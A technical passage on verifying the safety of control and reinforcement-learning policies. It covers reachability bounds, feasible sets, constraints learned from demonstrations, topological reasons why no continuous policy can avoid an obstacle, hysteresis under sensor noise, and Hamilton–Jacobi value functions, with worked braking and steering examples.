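Under-approximations are much rarer in practice than over-approximations. Goubault and Putot (2019), in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, argue for computing both, because a failed safety proof may be a false alarm. One of their small examples shows how a single linearisation can give both bounds. Let the state at some fixed time be f(x₀) = x₀² − x₀, with x₀ between 2 and 3. The true slice is [2, 6]. At the midpoint, f(2.5) = 3.75, and the slope of f lies between 3 and 5 on the interval. Moving half a unit from the midpoint changes f by at most 2.5, so the slice lies inside [1.25, 6.25]. The same move changes f by at least 1.5 in each direction, so the slice contains [2.25, 5.25], since f is continuous.

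If states above 5 are forbidden, the inner interval proves a violation. If only states above 6.5 are forbidden, the outer interval proves safety. The system is unsafe with the limit at 5.5 and safe with the limit at 6.1, but neither interval proves either result. Splitting the set of initial states at 2.5 settles both cases, because the same calculation for the upper half gives an inner interval that extends up to 5.81 and an outer interval that ends at 6.06.

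To prove a violation in several dimensions, one must show that the system reaches the whole forbidden combination of values at once, so an inner interval for each coordinate is not enough. For example, a system that only reaches points with equal coordinates can cover [0, 1] in both and never reach (0, 1). A single bad disturbance is enough to refute safety, but Goubault and Putot also compute stronger "robust" inner sets, whose states the system can reach from some permitted start whatever the disturbance does.

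The constraint set may also be approximate. If it rules out every position another car might occupy, it probably rules out too much. A proof of safety against this enlarged forbidden region is still valid, but reaching a pair in the region no longer proves that a collision is possible.

### Allowed, feasible and reached states

Satisfying the constraint now does not guarantee satisfying it later. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) therefore distinguish three sets of states in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The constraint set contains the states that are allowed now. The feasible set of a policy contains the states from which that policy never violates the constraint, and the largest feasible set contains the states from which at least one policy never does. Each policy's feasible set lies inside the largest one, which lies inside the constraint set. In their example, a fast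 vehicle too close to an obstacle is in an allowed state, but every policy eventually violates the constraint from there.

For example, suppose a car drives towards a wall under the constraint that the gap must not fall below zero. Its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s², but its learned policy always brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s with full braking and 40 m under its policy. The policy's initial set contains gaps from 50 to 60 m at this speed.

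| Gap at 20 m/s | In the constraint set | In the largest feasible set | In the policy's feasible set | Reached from the initial set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50 m | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 m | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 15 m | Yes | No | No | No |

At 15 m the car has not yet hit anything, but even under full braking it will crash after 0.92 s, at 12.6 m/s. At 30 m the crash is due to the policy, since one that braked harder would stop the car in time. Of the four columns, only the last depends on the initial set. The closed loop is safe up to T exactly when the whole initial set lies in the policy's feasible set for the horizon T. With a horizon of half a second, the car at 15 m counts as feasible because the crash happens after the horizon ends.

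Trained policies often have a smaller feasible set than the physics allows. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) studied a similar braking task in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. They traced the boundary of the largest feasible set by simulating maximum braking from a dense grid of states, then trained policies with five methods and tested each from the same 15 starts. The policy from their method stopped in time from all 15, so a safe policy existed for every start. Three of the other four policies failed from at least one start.

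When the constraint moves, feasibility also depends on time, so the feasible sets become sets of pairs, each a state and a time. In an example by Fisac and colleagues, a square obstacle with sides of 0.2 moves down at speed 1 towards a vehicle whose top speed is 0.5. Below the obstacle is a triangular "shadow", about 0.17 deep, whose states are allowed at the start even though the vehicle cannot avoid a collision from them.

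States from which a collision is unavoidable are harder to find one time at a time than states the system can reach. In a system that Mitchell analyses, a vehicle approaches an obstacle that occupies [−1, 0] at any speed between 1 and 3. If it starts at 0.9, it will hit the obstacle at any of these speeds. At the lowest speed it enters the obstacle at t = 0.9, but at the highest it enters at t = 0.3 and has left by t = 0.63. Since there is no single time at which the vehicle is inside the obstacle for every choice of speed, a method that computes the states that must be inside separately for each time misses this starting state. The backward reachable tube includes it because the tube lets the time of the collision depend on the choice of speed. Value functions, the usual way to compute this tube, handle this dependence correctly.

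R also can't be used to determine whether a safer policy exists, because it covers only one policy from one initial set. Mitchell proves that, among the sets he compares, only the backward tube always gives the correct answer to that question.

### Constraints learned from safe demonstrations

The difference between forbidden and doomed states matters when engineers infer the constraint from examples instead of writing it down. In inverse constraint learning, an algorithm takes demonstrations from an expert who completes tasks safely, finds highly rewarding behaviour that the expert avoided, and infers that a constraint must forbid it. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that the algorithm recovers the states from which the expert could not have avoided failure, rather than the failure set one might expect, such as the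 positions of the trees in a forest.

The argument starts from the lemma that an expert who must avoid the failure set has exactly the same best policies as one who must avoid the backward tube. A policy that never fails cannot enter the tube, because entering it leads to failure, and a policy that stays out of the tube also avoids the failure set, which the tube contains. Safe demonstrations alone therefore cannot show which of the two sets the expert was required to avoid.

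The main theorem describes one round of idealised learning. A learner with no constraint optimises the reward plus a bonus for randomness, which makes it visit every state with some probability. The expert optimises the same objective while avoiding failure. A classifier then learns to give high scores to the learner's states and low scores to the expert's. The best possible score for a state s is

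c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ measures how often each visits s. The score is infinite exactly where the expert never goes, and in this idealised setting that is the backward tube.

This last step assumes that the expert visits every state outside the tube. In general, the classifier marks every state outside the forward tube of the demonstrations as forbidden, including harmless states that no expert visited. Demonstrations of many tasks, with different starts and goals, reduce this problem but do not remove it.

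Qadri and colleagues simulated a small car-like robot, described by its position and heading, that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Its nominal speed was 0.6, and a disturbance could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5 either way and turn at up to 1.5 radians per second. For a less agile version, both limits were 0.7. The team trained expert policies that were given the obstacle's location, collected about 200 demonstrations for each version, and ran an existing constraint-learning algorithm on the demonstrations. For comparison, they computed the true backward tubes on a grid with 200 points in each of the three dimensions.

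The less agile robot had a clearly larger tube, and the constraint learned from its demonstrations was also larger. When facing the obstacle, this robot can reverse at only 0.1, while the agile robot can reverse at 0.9, faster than any disturbance can push it forward, so for the agile robot a collision rarely becomes inevitable before contact. Both learned constraints resembled the corresponding tubes in plots, and the paper attributes the errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations covered poorly. The numerical scores are harder to interpret because the paper's text presents them as agreement with the tubes, while the caption presents them as agreement with the failure set. The experiment covers only one three-dimensional system, but it suggests that the effect went unnoticed because earlier studies commonly used agile systems, whose tubes are almost the same as the failure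 set.

A learned constraint therefore depends on the expert's dynamics, which matters when engineers reuse it on another machine. In the braking example, suppose the demonstrations come from a car that can brake at only 5 m/s². The learned constraint forbids gaps below 40 m at 20 m/s. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² stays safe under this constraint but must keep a gap 15 m longer than it needs. If it starts with a gap of 30 m at that speed, no policy can satisfy the constraint.

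Transfer from a more agile machine to a less agile one works better. If the expert was so agile that its tube equals the failure set, the learned constraint is the true one. Qadri and colleagues' lemma implies that the learned constraint causes no excess caution even when the expert is only moderately agile, although they expect some. The proof works for any set that contains the failure set and lies inside the new machine's tube, and a more agile expert's tube is such a set. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² and inherits the constraint of a car that brakes at 8 m/s² still needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, the same distance as if the wall were its only constraint. This holds if the new policy plans ahead with its own dynamics. An alarm that sounds when the car enters the inherited set, 25 m from the wall, would come too late.

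Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all of the constraints forbid, but they have not tested this. If the tubes are nested, as they are for the two braking cars, the intersection is just the tube of the most agile system. The intersection could be smaller than any single tube if the systems have different strengths, such as one that brakes well and one that turns well.

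## When no continuous policy can be safe

A closed loop is safe when its reachable tuple R lies inside the augmented constraint set C̃. Sometimes no continuous policy can achieve this, even though a safe route exists from every permitted starting state. This happens when the system has to pass an obstacle on the left from some starting states and on the right from others.

Suppose a car drives forward at a fixed 10 m/s and can choose only its sideways speed, up to 1 m/s either way. An obstacle 20 m ahead blocks all sideways positions y between −1.5 and 1.5 m, with positive y on the left. The car reaches the obstacle after 2 s and can move at most 2 m sideways by then. It can therefore pass on the left only if it starts at −0.5 m or further left, and on the right only if it starts at 0.5 m or further right.

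Suppose the car can start anywhere from −1 to 1 m. Every start has a safe route, but a car starting at 1 m must pass on the left and a car starting at −1 m must pass on the right. Under a continuous policy, the position after 2 s depends continuously on the start. This position is at least 1.5 m for the start at 1 m and at most −1.5 m for the start at −1 m. By the intermediate value theorem, it takes every value in between, so some starts hit the obstacle. A steep policy can narrow the strip of failing starts but can't remove it. Grönwall's inequality implies that the strip is at least 5.5 cm wide if the closed loop has Lipschitz constant 2 per second, and at least 0.14 mm wide if the constant is 5 per second.

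The car always crosses the obstacle's line at the same moment, so one number, its position at the crossing, is enough here. For vehicles that can also slow down, stop or turn back, Zou and colleagues use loops.

### Loops that cannot shrink

A loop in a set is a continuous curve that stays in the set and ends where it began. Shrinking a loop means moving it continuously until it becomes a single point, while keeping it closed and inside the set. In a plane with a round obstacle removed, a loop that goes once round the obstacle cannot shrink. A loop winds round the obstacle a whole number of times, so this number cannot change as the loop moves continuously, and it is zero for a single point.

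Zou and colleagues call a set Y contractible within a larger set X if every loop in Y can shrink to a point inside X. Their formula for the shrinking movement omits the condition that the loop stays closed. Without that condition, any loop could open and retract along itself to a point, as the helix did in the earlier example, so every Y would count as contractible. The movement they construct in their main proof keeps the loop closed, so adding the condition repairs the definition without changing the argument.

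Textbooks use "contractible" for a stronger property, that the whole set can shrink to a point within itself. The surface of a sphere lacks this property because it cannot shrink this way without tearing, even though every loop on it can shrink to a point. A set that is in one piece and in which every loop can shrink to a point is usually called "simply connected".

### The lemma and its two theorems

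Lemma 2 of Zou and colleagues has five conditions:

1. The policy is Lipschitz continuous.
2. The dynamics are Lipschitz continuous.
3. The closed loop is safe up to time T.
4. Every trajectory is in a goal set at time T.
5. The goal set is contractible within the constraint set.

The conclusion is that R is contractible within C̃.

The proof takes any loop ℓ in R and shrinks it in two stages. Each point ℓ(s) of the loop is a pair of state and time, and the times may differ along the loop. In the first stage every pair runs forward along its own trajectory, by the truncated transition function:

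H(s, r) = F̃(ℓ(s), r),  for r from 0 to T.

Conditions 1 and 2 make this movement continuous. The pairs move only along trajectories that start in the initial set, so the loop stays in R and, by condition 3, in C̃. After T seconds all the clocks have stopped at T, and by condition 4 all the states are in the goal set. In the second stage, the clock stays at T, and by condition 5 the loop can shrink to a point without leaving the allowed states.

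Theorem 1 uses the contrapositive of the lemma. Suppose someone plans the best trajectory from each start separately, and the resulting reachable tuple contains a loop that cannot shrink in C̃. If the plan is safe and reaches a suitable goal set, the lemma implies that no continuous policy produces it. In an example from Zou and colleagues, the best route from start a passes the obstacle on the right, and the best route from start b passes it on the left. The loop follows the trajectory from a to its end a′, crosses the goal set to b′, runs back along the other trajectory to b, and returns to a through the initial set. It winds round the column that the obstacle forms in state-time space. The theorem concerns optimality, so a continuous policy that takes a worse route may still be safe.

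Theorem 2 addresses safety itself. It adds a sixth condition, that the initial set contains a loop that cannot shrink to a point within the constraint set, and proves that the six conditions contradict one another. For example, suppose a robot may start anywhere in a ring around a table and must reach a charger on one wall by time T. The ring of starts at time 0 is a loop in R. If a continuous policy were safe and always reached the charger, this loop would shrink to a point inside C̃ by Lemma 2. Dropping the time coordinate from every stage would then shrink the ring within the allowed positions, which is impossible because the table is in the way. A safe policy that always reaches the charger must therefore send some neighbouring starts on the far side of the table round it in different directions.

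### A shorter proof for left and right

The left-right case has a more direct proof. The map Φ from initial states and times to reached pairs is one-to-one with a continuous inverse, so R has the same topology as X_init × [0, T]. If the initial set is simply connected, so is R, and every loop in R can shrink to a point within R. If the closed-loop system is safe, R lies in C̃, so every loop in R can also shrink to a point within C̃.

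We can also use this argument to locate the failure. Let α(s) be a path of starts from a to b. The map (s, t) → Φ(α(s), t) sends a filled rectangle into R. Two opposite edges become the trajectories from a and b, and the other two become the starts along α and their final positions. If the loop formed by these edges winds round the obstacle's column, the rectangle's image must cross the column, so at least one start along α leads to a collision.

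The second version requires only that Φ be continuous. It therefore covers a continuous network that samples the state every 0.1 s and holds each command, since the trajectory still varies continuously with the initial state. It also covers disturbances, because one can apply it to each disturbance signal separately.

The proof uses the goal condition only to show that the loop winds round the obstacle. When the goal set lies entirely beyond the obstacle, every start between a and b must also end there. Without the condition, a continuous policy could be safe by steering left from starts on the left, steering right from starts on the right, and stopping in front of the obstacle from starts in the middle, which would never reach the goal. The line of final positions would then run from a′ back round the obstacle to the stopped vehicle and forward again on the other side to b′, so the loop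 would not enclose the obstacle.

This kind of stalling is well known in robot navigation. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) cites an earlier result that a continuous, time-invariant controller for a robot among round obstacles has at least one saddle point per obstacle. A saddle point is a resting point that attracts the robot from some directions and repels it in others.

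Theorem 2 depends more on the goal condition. A ring of starts is not simply connected, so the shorter proof does not apply, and a policy that leaves every robot parked is continuous and safe but fails the goal condition.

### What the premises leave open

A continuous policy can be safe if it passes the obstacle on the same side from every start. In the car example, this works for starts between −0.4 and 0.4 m, because all of them leave enough time to pass on the left. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that it lowers the reward. However, they write in their abstract that a feasible policy must change its action abruptly whenever the obstacle-free state space is not simply connected, which is more than their theorems prove. A hole in the allowed region forces a jump only under a further condition, such as when the starts surround the hole or the dynamics force different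 starts to different sides.

Letting the policy depend on time does not help with a permanent obstacle. If π(x, t) is Lipschitz in the state and continuous in time, Φ is still continuous, and the filled rectangle still crosses the column. Time dependence does help in other control problems. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, describes a shopping cart that cannot slide sideways and that no continuous policy of the state alone can bring stably to rest at a chosen position and heading. Continuous policies that also depend on time can do this for a broad class of systems without drift, which stay still when the controls are zero. The cart is hard to stabilize because of the limits on how it can move, and no forbidden region separates its possible trajectories.

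If the obstacle disappears before T, a policy with a clock can wait. Suppose a barrier 20 m ahead lifts after 6 s, the horizon is 10 s, and the vehicle must finish between 25 and 50 m from its start. Under this policy, the vehicle stays still for 6 s, accelerates smoothly to 10 m/s over the next second, and holds that speed. It passes the barrier's position at 8.5 s and finishes 35 m from its start. This works from every sideways position, with no jump in the commands. A vehicle without a clock could drive at a steady 3 m/s and reach the barrier's position after 6.7 s.

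In state-time space, the lifted barrier is a block that ends at 6 s, so a loop around it can slide over the top. Lemma 2 remains true, but the proof of Theorem 2 fails at the step that drops the time coordinate, because a position forbidden at 3 s may be allowed at 8 s. The later opening does not help the car with a fixed speed of 10 m/s, which reaches the barrier after 2 s.

A moving obstacle that stays for the whole horizon causes the same difficulty as a parked one. Its column leans, but measuring positions relative to the obstacle straightens the column without changing which loops can shrink to a point. The choice between passing on the left and on the right becomes a choice between passing ahead of the obstacle and behind it.

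In three dimensions, a loop around a ball can slip off over the top, so the argument with loops finds no obstruction. A drone can pass to the left from some starts and to the right from others if it flies over the ball from those in between. But suppose the starts form a disc facing the ball, and the drone passes on the nearest side from every point of the rim. The trajectories from the rim, together with the disc of starts and the disc of final positions, then form a closed surface around the ball. By the same reasoning as for the rectangle, a trajectory from somewhere inside the disc must hit the ball. A general theorem for this case has to use spheres instead of loops. The textbook form of contractibility is strong enough, because R inherits it from the initial set, and every sphere in R can then shrink to a point within R. A pillar too tall to fly over still obstructs loops, as an obstacle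 in the plane does.

### How a mixture policy produces a jump

The usual reinforcement-learning policy for continuous actions outputs a Gaussian distribution, and in use the controller takes its mean, which varies continuously with the state. Zou and colleagues' algorithm, multimodal policy optimisation (MUPO), uses a weighted mixture of k Gaussians instead:

π(u | x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) N(μᵢ(x), σᵢ²(x)).

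The weights gᵢ add up to 1. In use, the controller takes the mean μᵢ of the component with the largest weight. Suppose one component steers left at 0.5 and the other steers right at −0.5. As the car's position shifts from 1 cm right of the centre line to 1 cm left of it, the weight of the left-steering component rises from 0.49 to 0.51. All the network's outputs change smoothly, but the chosen action jumps from −0.5 to 0.5. A weighted average of the two means would change only from −0.01 to 0.01, which is almost straight ahead.

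Training has to find both routes and keep them separate. MUPO subtracts a large penalty from the reward whenever the car violates the constraint, and it fits the policy to a target distribution proportional to exp(Q(x, u)/α). Here Q estimates the long-term reward of action u, and α controls how strongly the target favours the best actions. When left and right are both good, the target has two peaks. Minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between distributions, tends to fit the policy to one peak, while minimising the forward version encourages it to cover both. MUPO uses a weighted sum of the two and reduces the weight of the forward version from 1 to 0 during training. It also limits the network's Lipschitz constant, to 1 in the experiments, so that no single component can approximate the jump with a very steep slope.

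In 2024, Zou and colleagues compared MUPO with soft actor-critic (SAC) and DSAC, a variant of SAC that estimates the whole distribution of future rewards. They used the two simulated driving tasks, Bypass with the parked obstacle and Encounter with the approaching vehicle. From the starts within a centimetre of the centre line, where the continuous policy had failed, MUPO's policy switched sides abruptly and satisfied the constraint. They also tested the approach on a wheeled robot moving at 0.3 m/s, far below road speed.

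DSAC is the closer comparison, since MUPO uses the same kind of reward estimate. But MUPO adds the forward divergence and the Lipschitz limit as well as the mixture, so the comparison does not isolate the mixture's effect. The failure of the continuous policy also does not prove that every continuous policy would fail. If the road leaves enough room to pass on one side from every start, a safe continuous policy exists and training did not find it.

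MUPO also requires choosing the number of mixture components in advance. Two were enough for these tasks, but Zou and colleagues note that a Gaussian mixture cannot approximate every distribution.

### Policies that generate actions from noise

More recent work uses diffusion or flow policies, which turn random noise into an action in small steps, to represent several routes. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) trained a flow policy by reinforcement learning on a 25-by-25 grid. At a point between goals, the policy's action distribution developed two peaks, and runs from the same start reached different goals. A Gaussian policy also reached the goals in that task. In a similar task with symmetric goals, *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a Gaussian policy hardly moved from points between the goals, because the directions toward opposite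 goals averaged out, while a diffusion policy kept several directions.

Diffusion policies can lose their separate routes too. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) attributes this to paths from different noise samples mixing and crossing during denoising, which averages the actions. Its remedy changes only how training assigns noise to actions, and it preserved the alternatives better in all seven tasks tested. Further training for reward can also narrow the range of routes. In an obstacle course with several valid routes, *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) limited how far such training could move the policy. The policy kept a broad set of routes with a limit of 0.01 but concentrated on a narrower set with a limit of 0.3.

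Randomness does not by itself remove the obstruction. In the example of the fixed-speed car, if a continuous network computes each command from the state and a Gaussian noise sample, the position on arrival is a continuous function of the start and all the noise samples. If some combinations of start and noise lead past the obstacle on the left and others on the right, some lead into it. These failing combinations fill a region of positive volume, so the probability of a collision from a randomly chosen start is above zero. This probability may be very small, but making it zero requires a discontinuous choice or a policy that keeps to one side.

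### Sensor noise at the jump

The main objection to a policy with a jump is that arbitrarily small sensor errors can make it switch direction repeatedly and steer into the obstacle. De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) demonstrated this in *Hysteresis-Based RL* with a vehicle that moves forward at speed 1 and chooses its sideways speed from five values between −1 and 1. They trained it with deep Q-learning, which scores each possible action and takes the best. The policy passed the obstacle on the left for y > 0 and on the right for y < 0. With errors of magnitude 0.1 in the measurement of y, the vehicle got past from y = 0.15 and y = −0.15 but crashed from y = 0, because wrong readings near the centre line kept steering it back towards the middle.

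In the worst case, a sensor with errors of up to 0.1 can report the wrong side whenever the vehicle is less than 0.1 from the centre line, and so keep the vehicle within that distance. Random errors are less severe but still cause trouble. Suppose the policy commands a sideways speed of 1 towards the side given by the reading, and each reading has an independent error spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. At a true position y within that range, with left as positive, the reading is on the left with probability (0.1 + y)/0.2, so the average sideways speed is 10y. If the controller samples very often, the vehicle nearly follows this average. The noise then turns the jump back into a continuous policy, and a vehicle that starts on the centre line tends to stay near it.

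The standard fix is to give the controller a memory, so that it keeps its choice until the evidence against it is clear. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a thermostat does this when it switches on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. HyRL, a method developed by de Priester and colleagues, first trains an ordinary policy and finds the critical states where that policy changes direction. It then extends the left and right regions so that they overlap around those states, and trains a separate policy on each region. A stored variable q records which policy is active and changes only when the measured state leaves that policy's region. With the same noise, HyRL steered the vehicle past the obstacle from all five starts tested, including y = 0.

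De Priester and colleagues require the overlap to be wider than the noise, and their simulations indicate a width of at least 0.11 for noise of magnitude 0.1. A width of 0.11 is too small if the errors can reach 0.1 in either direction, because two readings of the same position can then differ by 0.2. In that case, the overlap has to be wider than 0.2 to prevent noise alone from switching the policy back and forth.

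The overlap must also contain only states from which both routes are still safe. For the fixed-speed car, this region is 1 m wide at 20 m from the obstacle and shrinks to a single point at 15 m, so the controller has to commit to a route early. MUPO has no memory of its earlier choice, because it selects a component afresh from the current state.

Sontag describes another form of memory, in which the controller keeps its chosen direction for a minimum time before it measures the state again. Samples must be frequent enough to control the system, but far enough apart that the state moves further than the measurement error between samples. Memory also matters when the switching information is accurate. *SAC-MoE* (2025) used an oracle to switch between two learned policies in a simulated vehicle whose dynamics changed between two modes. The vehicle got stuck at the boundaries between modes,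 oscillating between conflicting policies, and the combination earned less reward than one of the policies alone.

*Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (Elamvazhuthi, 2026) instead adds noise to the controls. The controller pulls the system towards its target and adds random motion whose strength grows with the square of the distance from the target. This motion frees the system from places where it would otherwise stall and dies out at the target, which the system approaches with probability 1. However, the result has no deadline, and the system may linger for a long time near a non-convex obstacle. The model also assumes that the obstacle's surface reflects the system back into the allowed region, so it permits contact that a car would have to avoid.

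### Earlier topological results

Researchers knew the basic reason a safe policy may need a jump long before Zou and colleagues, who present themselves as the first to identify it. In 1999 Sontag illustrated it with a dog that has to reach a cat behind an obstacle and must decide somewhere whether to go left or right. He traced the need for a discontinuous decision to a theorem of John Milnor. The states from which a smooth system converges to a stable resting point always form a region with the same shape as a whole Euclidean space, which has no holes. A plane with an obstacle removed has a hole, so it cannot be such a region.

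Farber (2001), in *Topological complexity of motion planning*, proved a related result for planners, which receive a start A and a goal B and return a path between them. A planner whose path varies continuously with both A and B exists exactly when the space is contractible in the textbook sense. Given such a planner and a fixed start A₀, sliding every point B back along its path to A₀ shrinks the whole space to A₀. Conversely, if the space can shrink to A₀, a planner can move from A to A₀ along the path A takes as the space shrinks, then follow B's path in reverse to reach B.

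Farber also counted how many continuous rules a planner needs when one is not enough. It needs two in a plane with a disc removed and three in three-dimensional space with a ball removed. If the goal is fixed, two are enough in both cases. His theorem covers any continuous planner but does not account for dynamics or a deadline.

Control engineers already treated the obstruction as common knowledge by the time Zou and colleagues wrote. Dimarogonas (2019), in *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space*, called it well known and used hysteresis to get past a ball-shaped obstacle. Berkane and Bisoffi (2021), in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, extended the approach to several obstacles, switching between a mode that heads for the target and one that avoids obstacles. *Lyapunov based dynamic controller designs for reach-and-avoid problems* (2024)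 also includes a discrete decision near each obstacle, because otherwise the controlled system could stop there.

Earlier work had also made the link to learned policies. In 2022, De Priester and colleagues connected topological obstructions with reinforcement learning and remarked that a continuous network has difficulty learning opposite actions for nearby states. *Online Learning for Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) noted that shifting a centred obstacle slightly to one side reverses the best steering direction. Zou and colleagues add a proof for Lipschitz policies with a hard constraint and a fixed deadline, and a training method that produces the jump. Most of the earlier control results concern convergence to a target over unlimited time.

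In an earlier paper on safety without a target, *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*, Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021) ask when a continuous policy can make every trajectory on the edge of a safe region move inward. Their test uses the Euler characteristic, which for a shape built from points, edges, faces and so on is the number of even-dimensional pieces minus the number of odd-dimensional ones. It is 1 for a disc and 0 for a ring. For a unicycle, which can roll and turn but not slide sideways, no continuous policy of the state alone can make every trajectory on the edge move inward if the safe region is bounded and its Euler characteristic is not zero.

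This test and the loop argument detect different obstructions. If the constraint restricts only the unicycle's position and allows every heading, the safe region's Euler characteristic is zero for any number of obstacles, so the test does not rule out a safe policy. The loop argument can still rule one out if the unicycle must reach the far side of an obstacle by time T from every start.

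## Hamilton-Jacobi value functions over state and time

The loop argument can rule out all continuous policies at once, but it cannot show whether one particular policy is safe from a given start. A value function can. For a closed loop without disturbances it is

V(x, t) = the maximum of h(x(τ)) over all τ from t to T,

where x(τ) is the trajectory that passes through state x at time t. V(x, t) is therefore the worst value of h that the system will meet before the horizon. The closed loop is safe up to T exactly when V(x, 0) ≤ 0 for every x in X_init. The size of V is informative too. If h is an obstacle's radius minus the distance from its centre, V(x, 0) = −2 means that a car starting at x comes within 2 m of the obstacle but no closer.

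The states with V(x, 0) ≤ 0 form the policy's feasible set for the horizon, and those with V(x, 0) > 0 form its backward reachable tube. A single computation of V is therefore enough to check whether the policy is safe from any initial set. Much of the literature uses the opposite signs, with negative values for unsafe states, which swaps every maximum and minimum in the formulas.

### From one time step to an equation

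In discrete time, the value function follows from a short rule. Let F(x, u) be the state one step after x under action u. For a fixed policy π,

V_k(x) = max{h(x), V_{k+1}(F(x, π(x)))},  with V_N(x) = h(x).

The worst value from step k onward occurs either at step k or later, and V_{k+1} gives the worst later value. So a computer can work backward from the horizon one step at a time. The same rule works for a digital controller that holds each command between samples, provided that the worst value of h during the interval replaces h(x).

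To find out what the best possible policy could achieve, we replace the policy's action with the best one. This gives the recursion that Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*:

V_k(x) = max{h(x), min over u of V_{k+1}(F(x, u))}.

If there is a disturbance d, the minimum over u becomes a minimum over u of the maximum over d.

The continuous-time equation comes from making the step very short. Over a step of length δ, the state moves by about δf(x, u, d), so the value at the end of the step is about

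V(x, t) + δ(V_t + ∇V·f).

Here V_t is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state, and ∇V is the list of its slopes in the state variables. Substituting this into the recursion and subtracting V(x, t) from both sides leaves

0 = max{h − V, δ(V_t + min over u, max over d, of ∇V·f)}.

A maximum of two numbers is zero when one of them is zero and the other is not positive. Dividing the second number by δ changes neither property, so

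max{h − V, V_t + min over u, max over d, of ∇V·f} = 0,  with V(x, T) = h(x).

This is a Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, and the part with the minimum and maximum is its Hamiltonian. If V = h, the worst moment is now, and the best action keeps V from rising afterwards. If V > h, the worst moment lies ahead, and V stays constant along the trajectory until then. Margellos and Lygeros (2009) prove in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* that V is Lipschitz continuous in state and time if f and h are bounded and Lipschitz.

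The order of the minimum and maximum determines which input can respond to the other. With the minimum outside, the disturbance can depend on the current control action. Mitchell and colleagues allow this because they would rather overestimate the unsafe set than underestimate it, but they don't let the disturbance depend on later actions. Margellos and Lygeros use the reverse order, in which the control responds to the disturbance. The order can change the sign of the Hamiltonian. For example, suppose ẋ = u·d, each input must be 1 or −1, and V has slope 1. The input chosen second then decides the sign of ẋ, so the Hamiltonian is 1 with the minimum outside and −1 with the maximum outside. The order makes no difference when the two inputs enter the dynamics as separate terms, as in the acceleration u₁ + w in the earlier car model.

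### Fixed policies, best policies and disturbances

We choose the Hamiltonian to match the safety question. To check a fixed policy without disturbances, we insert the policy's action, so there is nothing to optimise. To check a fixed policy under the worst disturbance, we insert its action and maximise over the disturbance. To ask whether any policy could be safe, we minimise over the actions. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) give the rule of thumb that "there exists" becomes a minimum and "for all" becomes a maximum. The rule applies directly here, since a state is safe if there exists an action signal that works for all disturbances.

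Standard reachability software minimises over the actions, so a value of −1 shows only that some policy is safe, and the learned policy may still crash. A positive value shows that every policy is unsafe, because no policy can achieve a value below the minimum.

A car braking in front of a wall shows the difference. Let p be its position in metres and v its speed, with

ṗ = v,  v̇ = u,  |u| ≤ 1.

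The wall is at p = 0, so h = p and the car must stay at p ≤ 0. Let s = T − t be the time left. For a car moving towards the wall (v ≥ 0), full braking keeps the position as low as possible at every later moment. The car stops after v seconds if the horizon allows it, and otherwise it is still moving at T. The best possible value is therefore

V = p + v²/2  if v ≤ s,
V = p + vs − s²/2  if v > s.

For v < 0 the car is driving away from the wall, so the worst moment is now and V = p.

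Now take a policy that brakes at only 0.5 and holds still once it has stopped. It needs 2v seconds to stop, so its value for v ≥ 0 is

V = p + v²  if v ≤ s/2,
V = p + vs − s²/4  if v > s/2.

From p = −0.7 and v = 1 with T = 3, the best value is −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2, and the policy's value is −0.7 + 1 = 0.3. A safe policy exists that stays at least 20 cm from the wall, but the evaluated policy hits the wall after 0.90 s at 0.55 m/s.

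The best-braking formula solves the equation in each range of v. When 0 ≤ v ≤ s, the slopes are V_t = 0, ∂V/∂p = 1 and ∂V/∂v = v. The Hamiltonian is the minimum of v + vu over u, which is v − v = 0 at u = −1, so adding V_t gives zero. When v > s, the slopes are V_t = s − v, ∂V/∂p = 1 and ∂V/∂v = s. The Hamiltonian is then v − s, and adding V_t again gives zero. In both cases h − V is not positive, so the maximum is zero, as required. When v < 0, h − V is zero and the other entry in the maximum is v, which is negative, so the maximum is again zero. At s = 0 the formula reduces to V = p = h. The slopes agree where the cases meet, at v = s and v = 0, so V is smooth everywhere.

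The policy's own value solves the fixed-policy equation in the same way. For v ≤ s/2, its slopes give v + 2v·(−0.5) = 0. It does not solve the best-policy equation, because full braking would give v + 2v·(−1) = −v, which is negative. Full braking is therefore a better action, and it would lower the value at rate v.

While the weak policy controls the car, the best-policy value starts at −0.2, rises at rate v/2, and reaches zero after 0.45 s. Full braking would prevent the collision up to that point, but nothing can afterwards, even though the collision is another 0.45 s away. Wang and colleagues describe safety filters that leave the learned policy in control while the best-policy value is safe and take over at the boundary. Here, a filter would apply full brakes after 0.45 s, and the car would stop exactly at the wall. A real filter needs some margin, and Wang and colleagues warn that switching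 back and forth at the boundary can make the motion erratic.

Finally, suppose a disturbance, such as a road slope, changes the acceleration by up to 0.2. At worst, it reduces full braking to 0.8 and the policy's braking to 0.3.

| Question | Hamiltonian | Value from (−0.7, 1), T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this policy safe? | ∇V·f(x, π(x)) | 0.3 |
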